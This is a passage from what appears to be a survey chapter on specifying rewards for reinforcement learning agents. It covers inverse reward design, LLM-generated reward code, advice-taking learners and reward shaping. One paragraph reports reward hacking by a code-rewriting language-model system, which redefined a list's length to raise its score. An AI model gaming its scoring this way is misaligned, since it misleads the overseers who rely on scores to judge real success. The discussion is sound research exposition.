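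For the delivery robot, suppose grass weights of −2 and −0.5 are equally likely and β is 1. Asking the designer to choose between a reward that leads to the dirt route and one that leads to the grass route provides an expected 0.99 − 0.48 = 0.51 bits of information. Asking them to choose between two rewards that both lead to the dirt route provides 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The robot is even less sure how the designer will answer the second question, but that answer would be random whichever weight is correct.

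The procedure starts with a pool of random rewards (100 in the main tests) and computes in advance how the agent would behave under each. It builds a question by repeatedly adding the reward from the pool that most increases the expected information, until the question reaches a set size. After the designer answers, the procedure updates the posterior with IRD and builds the next question. In another version, the designer sets the weights of one or a few features while the software fixes the rest at informative values.

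Mindermann and colleagues tested both versions with simulated designers, who answered 20 questions about flights or about a grid of hot and cold objects. Actively chosen questions led to better behaviour in new environments than random questions or ordinary IRD, and often recovered the true reward completely. Even small random questions did better than IRD after as few as five answers, although a choice among all the rewards was more informative at first. This suggests starting with broad questions and then asking narrower ones.

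The method could also infer rewards that included hundreds of interactions between features, using questions about simple weighted sums. When it instead assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum, it became confident and chose badly.

These are best-case results. The simulated designers followed the Boltzmann model with β = 0.5, and the inference assumed the same model and value. The simulation also ignored the possibility that real people find it harder to compare several rewards than two. Asking about a field without lava also can't determine the reward for lava.

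### Showing the designer where a draft may fail

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot choose a new environment instead of a new question. Each round has four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward, and the robot updates its posterior with IRD.
2. The robot draws a sample of possible environments from a simulator or a dataset.
3. For each one, it estimates how much a further draft written for that environment would reduce its uncertainty.
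4. It shows the designer the most informative environment, and the designer revises the reward to work there too, or writes a separate one for it.

Suppose the robot considers lava weights of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. On another field of dirt and grass, all three produce the same route, so a new draft would add no information. On a field of dirt and lava, the robot would stay on the dirt with the first weight and cross the lava with the other two, so it proposes that field. A designer who sees the robot drive through lava under the current draft can then add the missing feature, and the robot recalculates the posterior from all the drafts. The selection rule tends to find failures, even though it doesn't look for them directly, because a draft is most likely to be wrong where the plausible objectives disagree.

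The robot can propose a field with lava only if its source of environments contains one. A designer who never thought of lava may also leave it out of the simulator. Recordings of real conditions are better in this respect because they can include things nobody thought of.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simplified driving task, in which a car merges into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The task had about 274,000 possible layouts. With simulated designers, the method led to better driving in new layouts than showing the designers random layouts or the most crowded ones.

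They then asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to write rewards over four rounds. Because there was no true reward to compare against, they counted how often the resulting cars broke seven rules, such as no collisions or speeding. Rewards written with the method's layouts led to the fewest violations on average. The crowded layouts looked difficult but tended to repeat problems earlier drafts had already solved. Some of the failures the experts rated worst were near misses that broke none of the seven rules, so an automatic search for violations would not have found them.

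Each round takes a lot of computation because it compares 500 candidate rewards in 64 layouts, which means solving 32,000 planning problems. Solving them in large batches took about 4 minutes, but solving them one at a time, at the speed He and Dragan report, would take about three and a half hours. The method would be impractical if each problem required its own reinforcement learning run, and He and Dragan leave that problem open.

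### Training against every reward that correlates with the draft

Liu and colleagues' method from the previous section needs no further input from the designer. It trains the policy for the worst true reward that has a correlation of r with the draft. This makes the policy safer but provides no new information about what the designer wanted. The engineer fixes the draft, the reference policy and r before training starts, and training doesn't narrow the set of possible rewards.

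The policy that scored −0.2 at r = 0.6 in the earlier example would score +0.2 at r = 0.8. If the designer's answers justified the higher correlation, we would know that the policy must help, whereas at r = 0.6 it might do harm. But the method has no step for collecting those answers. Liu and colleagues trained policies at several values of r and kept the value that gave the best worst-case return. The value they kept ranged from 0.3 for a traffic task to 0.9 for controlling blood glucose. This procedure tunes the training but doesn't measure how well the draft matches the true reward.

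A second version of the method could help the designer write the next draft. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and finds the weights under which the policy would do worst. For example, a large weight on infections would show the designer that the policy could do badly if infections matter more than the draft implies. Liu and colleagues suggest using these weights to decide what to ask people, but they have not built that step.

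The warning covers only the features on the list. In a simulated pandemic, the draft included infections and restrictions but left out political cost, which was part of the true reward. When the researchers evaluated policies with features missing from training, the version with a feature list lost some of its advantage, while the general version was barely affected.

### Language models that write and revise reward code

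*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known system of this kind. The engineer gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The model writes 16 reward functions as code, and the system trains a policy on each. The system then scores how well each policy does the task, using a fitness function that the engineer also supplies. The model receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how the value of each part of that reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. Each run has five rounds, so five independent runs produce 400 drafts per task.

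On 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the experts who designed the tasks. Without the record of each reward's separate parts, its average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Eureka did better when it started from a human-written reward, even a poor one. Ma, Liang and colleagues suggest that people usually know which measurements matter but are worse at combining them.

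The fitness function that picked the winning drafts also decided the final comparison, which gave the search an important advantage. Eureka is therefore good at finding a reward that trains a robot towards a goal somebody has already defined, but it doesn't check whether that definition is right. If the fitness function for a delivery robot ignored lava, generating 400 drafts wouldn't help the robot avoid it.

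Later systems mostly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) organizes the drafts as a tree and tells the model that each new reward should have a higher task score. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation in three stages, using several performance measures as feedback. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reusable reward components and returns to an earlier pool when a round goes badly. Its average score beat the better of Eureka and RF-Agent by 25.2% on seven tasks classed as locomotion and by 6.6% on ten manipulation tasks, although it came first on only 6 of the 17. When Liu, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the system, the search often chose rewards that scored well during the search but did worse in the final test.

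A stronger search can also exploit a flawed score more effectively. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports frequent reward hacking among people using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code to raise a score. In one case, the system created its own type of list and redefined what its length meant. A second model that reviewed each experiment beforehand caught many common loopholes, but new ones still appeared during the search. The users were working on mathematics rather than robot rewards, but a system that searches for reward code relies on its fitness function in the same way.

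Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, do without the fitness function. Their system trains an agent on each reward draft, and a vision-language model then compares recordings of the agents racing and picks the better of each pair. A person watches the overall winner and writes a comment, which the system adds to the instructions for the next drafts. Before training, the system also scores drafts by how well they match the model's earlier choices, and it trains agents only on the highest-scoring ones. For example, a draft that matches 8 of 10 choices and contradicts the other 2 scores (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

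With one car on one track, the system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level agent with a reward function that experts had refined over time. The written comments are new evidence of what the designer wants, but one of the researchers wrote them, and they covered only one agent per round. All the other judgements came from the vision-language model, so the search would follow the model's judgements of good racing wherever they differed from the designer's.

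A language model can predict a lot of what people generally want. If Alice asked one for a reward function for buying flights, it would probably include a penalty for overnight flights even if she didn't mention them. That draft would be a sensible starting guess and could catch omissions that IRD would miss, but it wouldn't show how much Alice herself would pay to avoid flying overnight.

Feedback from the person can correct such guesses. In one Eureka experiment, people replaced the fitness function with written comments while teaching a simulated humanoid to run. Twenty people who had not been involved then compared videos of this humanoid and one trained on the best reward from the automatic search. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments, which ran slightly more slowly but had a safer and more stable gait, a quality the fitness function had left out. Eureka still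 outputs a single best draft instead of a posterior, so it has no estimate of which preferences are uncertain and no rule for deciding what to ask next.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a more targeted way to combine a written reward with human judgement. The system trains a policy on the designer's draft and asks a person to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's. It then corrects the draft only where the draft wrongly gave a high reward, and repeats the process. On the field of dirt and lava, the draft would send the delivery robot through the lava, while a cautious reference policy would take the dirt. If the person preferred the dirt route, the system would have a reason to lower the reward for crossing lava without changing the sound weights for moves and grass.

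## Giving advice to an agent while it learns

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and help the agent learn from it. Someone who sees the delivery robot turn into a dead end can tell it so, which takes less skill than rewriting the reward and less effort than demonstrating the whole route.

The idea of giving advice to a machine is almost as old as artificial intelligence. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that people could teach a machine English and then point things out to it, as they would to a child. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) described an "advice taker", a program that could learn by being told.

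### Five steps from words to behaviour

Around 1980, Frederick Hayes-Roth and colleagues turned this idea into a general framework. The survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) summarises it in five steps. Suppose somebody tells the delivery robot, "Don't spoil the lawn."

1. **Receive.** The robot asks for the advice, or the person offers it.
2. **Interpret.** The robot converts the words into an internal form, such as a rule about damage to the lawn.
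3. **Make usable.** "Don't spoil" is not an action, so the robot has to work out that its wheels damage grass and that it should avoid grass cells.
4. **Integrate.** The robot combines the rule with what it already knows, for example by lowering its estimate of any move onto grass.
5. **Judge.** The robot checks whether the advice is any good.

In most systems the engineer handles the second step by fixing the meaning of every possible input in advance. Many systems also merge the last three steps into one. The first working advice-taker, a card-playing program from 1981, received concepts, rules and rules of thumb written in the programming language LISP, so its advisers had to be programmers.

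Najar and Chetouani divide advice into two kinds. General advice contains everything the learner needs, so a person can give it before training starts. Contextual advice makes sense only at a particular moment. For example, a robot can't follow "turn left" unless it knows which junction the speaker means.

| Kind of advice | Example | When the person gives it |
|---|---|---|
| General constraint | "Stay off new grass" | Before training |
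| General instruction | "If the gate is shut, take the road" | Before training |
| Contextual instruction | "Turn left" | Just before the action |
| Evaluative feedback | "Good" | Just after the action |
| Corrective feedback | "You should have turned left" | Just after the action |

A person can also give contextual advice on a recording, but each remark still has to refer to a specific moment in it. General advice takes less of the adviser's time but requires them to foresee the situation. With contextual advice, someone who has never thought about lava can still shout a warning when they see the robot heading towards it.

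### Rules that become part of a neural network

Maclin and Shavlik (1994), in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements*, let an observer watch an agent learn and offer it suggestions at any time. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. A neural network produced the estimates. The observer wrote advice in a simple programming language, and the system inserted it directly into the network.

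Lecture slides from Kansas State University (2000) show advice of this kind for an agent learning to play a video game with enemies and movable obstacles. In one rule, if an enemy is near and to the west and an obstacle is near and to the north, the agent should move east and then north, which takes it away from the enemy and around the obstacle. In another, if the agent is surrounded, an enemy is near, and the agent can push an obstacle east, it should keep pushing and moving east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded.

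The system adds new hidden units to the network, which are small calculations between its inputs and its outputs. For the first rule, a unit could take two inputs, each 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not, and compute

output = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 × enemy to the west + 4 × obstacle to the north − 6)))

The output is 0.88 when both conditions hold and 0.12 when only one does, so the unit approximates a logical "and". If a connection with a weight of 5 links this unit to the estimate for moving east, the rule adds 4.4 to that estimate when both conditions hold and 0.6 when only one does. The advice to move north afterwards needs another unit that records the first move.

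The new units are ordinary parts of the network that later training can change, so the adviser doesn't have to be exactly right. If moving east earns less than the estimate, training lowers the connection's weight. Training can also adjust the conditions, for example by adding a connection from an input the adviser never mentioned.

Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced a statistically significant gain in expected reward, and that it helped no matter when during training the observer gave it. Their longer paper, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (1996), adds that a second round of advice could bring further gains, and that inserting advice into the network worked better than a naive way of using it.

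### Soccer advice in English

Few people want to write advice in a programming language. *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) describes work on two parts of a system that would accept advice in English. One part translated English into CLANG, a formal language for coaching teams in RoboCup, a simulated soccer competition. The other used CLANG rules to advise a learning agent.

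The translator learned patterns from 500 coaching statements, each written in both English and CLANG. Given an instruction that one player should pass to another whenever in possession, for example, it turns the words about possession into a formal condition and the words about passing into a formal action, then joins the two into a rule. It translated about a third of new sentences perfectly and got most of the others mostly right. That is too unreliable for unsupervised use, because losing a single "not" reverses the advice.

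Kuhlmann and colleagues tested the learner separately, with rules already written in CLANG. Three "keepers" tried to keep the ball from two "takers" on a field 20 metres square. The keepers received a constant reward for every time step they kept possession, and the player with the ball learned whether to hold it or pass. Whenever a rule applied, the system added 2 to the estimated value of an action the rule recommended, or subtracted 2 from the estimated value of an action it advised against.

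Unlike Maclin and Shavlik's rules, these bonuses never changed, but the agent could learn to cancel them. Suppose holding the ball is worth 8 and passing is worth 9, and the agent has estimated both correctly. Advice to hold adds a bonus of 2, which raises the total for holding to 10, so the agent holds but earns only 8. It then lowers its own estimate for holding from 8 to 6, which brings the total back to 8, and the agent passes again.

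The researchers tried four simple ideas that had occurred to them while watching the players.

| Advice | Result compared with no advice |
|---|---|
| Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres | Consistently longer possession |
| Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if no opponent is there | Longer possession |
| Pass if no opponent is in the way | Slightly longer possession |
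| Don't pass along the edge of the field | No consistent benefit |

To the researchers' surprise, the first two rules made the keepers play better but did not make them learn faster. Each comparison had only five training runs with advice and five without. Combining rules usually gave worse results than using one alone, though still better than none. The researchers suspected that rules recommending different actions cancelled each other out, as +2 for holding and +2 for passing would.

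### Advice about which action is better

A fixed bonus of 2 can be too small to matter or too large to be sensible, depending on the scale of the rewards. In 2005 Richard Maclin and colleagues introduced advice that only ranks two actions. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues (2009), in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, describe the method. Each rule has the form

if the condition holds, then Q(preferred action) − Q(other action) ≥ m

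where Q is the estimated total future reward and m is a small margin. The learner treats this as a soft constraint, which it may break at a cost. It chooses its estimates to minimize

size of the weights + C × misfit with experience + μ × misfit with advice

Here C and μ set how much the learner trusts its experience and the advice.

Suppose somebody advises the delivery robot to prefer dirt to grass by at least 1 point, but on every trip so far the dirt route has scored −8 and the grass route −7. To follow the advice, the robot would have to move its estimates by 2 points in total, which after n trips by each route adds 2n × C to the misfit with experience. Ignoring the advice adds a penalty of 2μ. If C is 1, μ is 10 and we leave the size of the weights aside, the robot follows the advice until it has made more than 10 trips by each route. The method also lowers μ over time, so experience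 usually outweighs the advice sooner.

Torrey and colleagues took most of their advice from another agent instead of a person. Their system extracted rules from an agent that had learned one soccer task and offered them to an agent learning another, which sped up learning substantially. A person still had to explain how the tasks corresponded and could add hints about the differences. For example, a good pass in the possession game only has to reach a teammate, but in a scoring game it should also bring the ball closer to the goal, so an agent that strictly followed the old passing rule would be pursuing the old objective.

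### Why this kind of advice cannot replace the reward

In every system described so far, the agent still learns from a hand-written environment reward and keeps advice only as long as the advice agrees with that reward. This is useful when the reward is right and the advice is doubtful, but when the reward is wrong, the agent learns to ignore good advice.

In the field of dirt and lava, this can happen after one trip. The written reward gives lava a weight of 0, so the lava route scores −4 and the dirt route −8. Suppose a bystander advises against lava, the system subtracts 2 from that route's value as in the soccer experiment, and the robot's own estimates start at 0. The dirt route then has a value of 0 and the lava route −2, so the robot takes the dirt on its first trip and scores −8. The dirt route's value is now below the lava route's −2, so on the second trip the robot drives through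 the lava and scores −4. It takes the lava route on every later trip too, so the advice, although correct, protects it only on the first trip.

A larger penalty would keep the robot off the lava route for longer, but a robot that explores would eventually discover the route's score. To keep the robot out of the lava permanently, the engineer has to change the reward or block the action. Advice-taking of this kind helps an agent learn a given objective faster but doesn't correct the objective, so it solves a different problem from inverse reinforcement learning or inverse reward design.

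### TAMER and COACH

Two other systems, TAMER and COACH, learn from a trainer's feedback instead of an environment reward. TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, trains a model to predict how the trainer would rate each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It doesn't need to add up future ratings if the trainer has already considered each action's consequences. A later version, Deep TAMER, used a neural network to learn tasks from screen images after short sessions of feedback. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) classifies TAMER and COACH as replacing the task reward, although some variants of TAMER combine the predicted ratings with an environment reward.

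COACH addresses a problem with treating feedback as a reward. James MacGlashan and colleagues showed in 2017 that people tend to judge an action by whether it improves on what the learner usually does, so the same action can earn praise early in training and criticism later.

Suppose the delivery robot's training field has a third route that takes 7 moves and crosses 1 grass cell, for a true score of −9. While the robot mostly drives across the grass and averages −10.5, a trainer will probably praise it for taking this route. Once the robot averages −8.1, the trainer will probably criticise it for the same route. A model that assigns the route one fixed rating can't match both responses and may settle on a rating near zero.

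COACH treats the feedback as an estimate of the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s) is the expected total reward if the agent behaves as it usually does. In the example, the third route's advantage is +1.5 early and −0.9 later, matching the trainer's responses. COACH makes actions with positive feedback more likely and actions with negative feedback less likely. Once the agent behaves as well as possible, the advantage of its usual action is zero, so the trainer can stop praising the agent without teaching it that the action has become worse.

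A trainer using TAMER or COACH can teach the robot to avoid lava because there is no written reward to counteract the training, but this also means that nothing corrects the trainer's mistakes. The trainer also has to watch the robot closely enough to respond to individual actions, whereas the soccer advisers wrote a rule once.

### How extra rewards for advice do harm

The simplest way to use advice is to add a bonus to the environment reward when the agent follows it. This is reward shaping, which designers also use when they write rewards by hand. The bonus can change what the agent learns to do, even when the advice sounds sensible.

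In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalised for moving away.

The incentive can be large, as in the 20-by-20 grid used for experiments in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020). The agent starts in the top-left corner and receives 1 point for reaching the bottom-right corner. The advice gives +1 for each move right or down and 0 for each move left or up. If the agent received this advice as a plain bonus, it would earn 39 points by taking the shortest path to the goal, which is 38 moves long. It would earn 5,000 by stepping right and left until the 10,000-step limit.

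Subtracting a point for each step back would remove the profit from circling. Potential-based shaping does this in general. As described earlier, it gives each state a potential Φ and pays

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a step from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount factor. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, each step closer earns +1 and each step away earns −1. Any loop earns 0, and every path from the starting corner to the goal earns a total bonus of 38, however long it is.

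With discounting, a single loop can appear profitable. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent is 5 steps from the goal. A step closer earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−5) + 4 = −0.5. But the later payments count for less. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each state's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, except at the two ends. An agent that steps back and forth forever collects a discounted total of 5, and an agent that goes straight to the goal also collects 5. The bonus therefore gives no reason to prefer either, and the environment reward decides.

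The potential must be zero wherever the task can end. If the delivery robot could also end the task at a charging station with a potential of 10, it would receive extra reward for stopping there without making the delivery. Engineers have to impose this condition explicitly when a program learns the potential.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based bonuses leave the best policies unchanged, and that no other kind of bonus based on single steps does so in every environment. In simple cases, adding the bonus has the same effect as starting the agent's estimates at the potential instead of at zero. The advice then works as an initial guess that the agent gradually corrects through experience.

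### The 2015 method and the flaw in its guarantee

A potential is an awkward form for advice. Somebody can easily say "moving right is usually good" but may have no idea what number to give each cell. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any advice into a potential automatically. Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), has the agent learn two sets of estimates at once. One set contains its usual estimates of future reward. The other, Φ, estimates how much advice reward each action will lead to, with the sign reversed. After each step the agent receives the bonus

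γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action and t counts the steps, because Φ keeps changing as the agent learns.

The proposal included a proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged as long as Φ starts at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, who include Harutyunyan, found an error in it. The bonuses do cancel along a path, but they leave behind the potential of the first action in the sum:

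shaped value of an action = true value − Φₜ(s, a)

The original proof used Φ₀, the potential at the start of training, which is zero. That is correct only for the first action the agent ever takes. After that, the agent's values contain the current potential, which differs between actions and can change which action looks best.

Suppose the agent is next to the goal, reaching it gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.3. Moving to the goal has a value of 1, while moving away and coming back has a value of 0.3² = 0.09 because it delays the reward by two steps. If a bad adviser gives a reward of +1 for moving away, Φ for that action falls to −1, and its shaped value becomes 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. This is greater than 1, so the agent moves away from the goal even though the adviser's rewards are not part of the task.

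Behboudian and colleagues tested such an adviser on a four-cell grid. Over 50 runs, the agent using DPBA did not settle on the best policy, while an agent without advice did. More exploration at the start didn't help. The original experiments had used only good advice, so they could not have revealed the problem.

Adding Φₜ back to the values before choosing an action corrects this flaw. With this change, the agent learned the best policy despite the bad advice, but good advice slowed it down. Suppose the agent received a bonus of 0.2 for an advised action when the potential was −0.2, and the potential has since fallen to −0.5. The action's value still contains the old bonus, but the correction subtracts 0.5, so the action looks 0.3 worse than it is.

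### Fading the advice out

Behboudian and colleagues then separated the advice from the reward altogether. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), the agent learns its estimates Q from the environment reward alone and learns Φ from the advice as before. The two meet only when it chooses an action:

choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ is negative for advised actions, so subtracting it favours them. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each attempt at the task until it reaches 0. From then on the agent relies only on Q, which never contained any advice.

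In the example of the agent next to the goal, moving away looks better as long as 0.09 + ξ is more than 1, so an agent with accurate estimates moves to the goal once ξ falls below 0.91. In the experiments, PIES found the best policy with bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an agent without advice, both on the 20-by-20 grid and in a task of balancing a pole on a cart.

| Method | Accepts any advice | Keeps the best policy | Learns faster with good advice |
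|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based bonus | No | Yes | Depends on the potential |
| DPBA | Yes | No | Yes |
| Corrected DPBA | Yes | Yes | No |
| PIES | Yes | Yes, after the advice fades | Yes |

These results depended on choosing how fast to fade out the advice. On the four-cell grid, the best settings faded it out over 5 attempts when it was bad and over 50 when it was good. An engineer who already knew the advice was bad would discard it instead of fading it out.

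In *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) let the agent learn from experience whether to follow advice. Before each attempt, the agent chooses between following the advice and its own policy, and it compares the scores. A standard method for making such choices can settle on mediocre advice, because an untrained policy scores badly at first. For example, if following the advice always scores 60, and the agent's own policy starts at 5 but could eventually reach 100, the early results strongly favour the advice.

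Their simplest remedy, Lazy PIES, tosses a coin before each attempt to choose between the advice and the agent's own policy. Once the average score of the agent's own policy overtakes that of the advice, it drops the advice permanently. In this example, if the agent's own policy improved by 5 points with each use, it would overtake the advice after 24 uses, or about 48 attempts. Two other versions estimate how far each option could still improve. Satsangi and Behboudian report that all three used good advice and recovered from bad advice in tests that included the video game Pong.

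These methods automate the fifth step of advice-taking, but they judge advice by the environment reward. If that reward leaves out lava, a warning about lava is judged to be bad advice, because the agent scores −8 if it follows the warning and −4 if it ignores it. If a method guarantees that advice cannot change the best policy, then advice cannot correct the reward either.

### What the guarantees cover

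Bahrpeyma's survey treats DPBA as having no guarantee that still holds, and PIES as recovering the best policy in the limit, as the influence of the advice disappears. It also compares 21 methods that add a bonus to the reward and revise that bonus during training. The six that provably leave the best policies unchanged all derive the bonus from the agent's own experience. None of the 21 uses live human feedback. Systems that do, such as TAMER and COACH, either replace the reward or act on the policy directly.

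Even a sound guarantee covers only which policy is best, not how quickly the agent finds it. Bahrpeyma cites experiments in which potential-based bonuses substantially impaired learning. In another study, adding the same constant to every potential changed how well neural-network agents learned, although in theory it should make no difference.

Software can also break the cancellation that the guarantee depends on. Many agents store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. Suppose there is no discounting and an agent steps from state A to state B and back when their potentials are 0 and 1. The bonuses are +1 and −1. Later the potentials rise to 1 and 2. If the software updates only the potential of the state the agent enters at each step, the bonuses become 2 − 0 = 2 and 1 − 1 = 0, so the loop adds 2 points. Updating both potentials restores the total to 0, but the agent must then learn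 from bonuses that keep changing, and the theory doesn't show how well it will do so.

For an engineer who trusts the reward and wants human help, the simplest safe option may be to ask people for intermediate states instead of rules or ratings. Bahrpeyma describes a 2021 method in which people name states the agent should pass through, which is easier than specifying potentials. Somebody could tell the delivery robot to pass the gate and then the bridge, and the potential would rise at each one. A 2026 system instead learns the potential from a vision-language model's judgements. Both turn the advice into bonuses that cancel over loops, so a poor suggestion can waste the agent's time but can't make circling worthwhile, as long as the software calculates the bonuses consistently.

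## Reading advice as evidence about the objective

Most of the advice systems described so far treat the written reward as correct, so a robot follows a warning about lava only until that reward contradicts it. The robot can instead treat the warning as evidence of what the person wants, and change the reward it pursues. Some researchers do this by adding advice to inverse reinforcement learning as a constraint, and others by modelling the adviser as someone who chooses their words to be helpful. Developers of language models have a model use written advice to criticise or score answers.

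### Advice as a constraint on the reward

Kunapuli, Odom and colleagues (2013), in *Guiding Autonomous Agents to Better Behaviors through Human Advice*, extend Ng and Russell's linear program, which looks for a small reward under which the demonstrator's actions beat the alternatives by as much as possible. An adviser says which actions or states to prefer and which to avoid. The program becomes

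maximize −Σ |r(s)| + λₜ Σ ξᵢ + λₐ Σ ζⱼ, subject to value(preferred) − value(avoided) ≥ ζⱼ + δⱼ

Here r(s) is the reward of state s, ξᵢ is the margin by which the demonstrated action beats the alternatives in state i, and ζⱼ is the extra margin for the j-th piece of advice. The engineer sets λₜ and λₐ, the weights on demonstrations and advice, and δⱼ, the minimum margin the advice must have. If the two sources conflict, the program's solution can rank a demonstrated action below an alternative.

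Suppose someone tells the delivery robot that dirt is better than lava, and dirt cells have a reward of 0. The demonstrations contain no lava, so only the advice and the preference for small rewards affect the lava weight. The adviser hasn't said how much worse lava is, so the engineer's settings determine that. If λₐ is above 1, the program pushes the weight down to its lower limit, say −10. If λₐ is below 1 and δ is 0, the weight stays at 0 and the advice has no effect. Setting δ to 3 guarantees a weight of −3 or lower, which is enough to keep the robot on the dirt.

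Kunapuli and colleagues first tried the method on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the top-right and could move north, east or north-east. The demonstrator moved at random. Choosing all three moves equally often is optimal only if they are equally good, so without advice the program returned a reward of zero everywhere, and the agent also moved at random. The researchers then added nine pieces of advice, marking north-east as the best move on each diagonal square except the goal. With this advice, the program inferred a usable reward from the same random demonstrations.

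Advice about the rewards themselves worked less well. The researchers asked for rewards that rose steadily along the diagonal. The program's rewards did rise, but they were negative on the squares near the start, so an agent there would step off the diagonal to avoid them and take longer to reach the goal.

Tests in four simulated tasks compared learning with and without advice.

| Task | States | Effect of advice |
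|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with four pits | 25 | Close to the best behaviour; without advice, the agent never reached the goal more than half the time |
| Sailing across a lake | 51 | More boats finished; without advice, the agent caught up after more demonstrations |
| Controlling two sets of traffic lights | 256 | Shorter waits |
| Driving on a motorway | 400 | Longer distances driven |

Advice about states worked better than advice about actions in every task except driving. When the researchers left out 10% of the states that the advice should have covered, good demonstrations filled some of the gaps. Getting 10% of the states wrong did more harm than leaving them out.

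Advice also significantly improved behaviour in states the demonstrator never visited. A person who always avoids a pit gives the learner no evidence of what is wrong with it, but can easily explain the problem. In these tests, however, the advice was already in the form of constraints, so nobody had to interpret it.

### Combining a demonstration with a sentence

Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, start from ordinary sentences. Suppose a person guides a robot arm carrying a mug around a laptop and says, "Stay away from the laptop." The robot records 19 numbers describing its own position and its surroundings. A language model marks the ones that matter for the instruction, and the system then fits a reward by minimizing

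misfit with the demonstrations + λ × change in reward when irrelevant numbers change

If the person says only "Stay away", another language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path. A detour around the laptop suggests that they meant the laptop. In simulation and on a real robot arm, the method did up to 15% better than earlier ways of combining language with IRL, and used up to 4.7 times less data.

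The language model can still be wrong about which features matter. As described earlier, demonstrations on the delivery robot's training field cannot distinguish the true weights from 0 per move and −1 per grass cell. Someone may say "keep off the grass" because grass needs mentioning, even though distance also matters. If the model then marks distance as irrelevant, the method will choose the wrong pair of weights, and the robot will make needless detours on other fields.

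### Instructions and descriptions

To avoid such mistakes, a robot can consider why the person chose those words. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) models an adviser who picks the message that will earn the listener the most reward. The adviser can give an instruction, which names an action, or a description, which gives the value of a feature.

Their example is a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. Suppose green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spots add 1, stripes subtract 1 and a plain texture changes nothing. That makes nine kinds of mushroom, and each patch contains three of them. The current patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2).

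If the guide says "take the spotted red one", the tourist earns 1 in this patch but averages only 0.25 in later patches, because two-thirds of them have no spotted red mushroom and the tourist then picks at random. If the guide instead says "green is worth 2", the tourist has to guess in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, and averages −0.67. With the same description, the tourist averages about 1.29 in later patches.

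The model combines the two figures according to the horizon H, the number of patches the tourist will visit:

value of a message = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in later patches

Over two patches, the instruction averages 0.63 and the description 0.31. Over three patches, the instruction averages 0.50 and the description 0.63. In general, instructions are better when a person supervises each decision, and descriptions when the agent will act alone for longer.

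### An experiment with 99 guides

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide chose one message from a menu for each of 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 messages. The tourists were visiting one, two or four patches, and the guide could see only the current one. Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to the others.

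The researchers then gave the messages to several simulated listeners. A literal listener follows an instruction when it can, or takes a description at face value. A pragmatic listener infers which feature values would have made the guide choose that message. The table shows the average reward per later patch, out of a possible 1.75. It also shows regret for listeners that started from the message and then learned from experience. Regret is the total reward lost over 25 choices compared with always picking the best mushroom.

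| Listener | Future reward | Regret after 25 actions |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the number of patches | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number of patches | 0.94 | 9.55 |

Pragmatic interpretation raised future reward by 0.42 on average for instructions but lowered it by 0.07 for descriptions. In the model, guides exaggerate when that helps the tourist, but the participants almost always told the truth. A listener that interpreted only the instructions pragmatically and took descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97.

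### Inverse reward design applied to words

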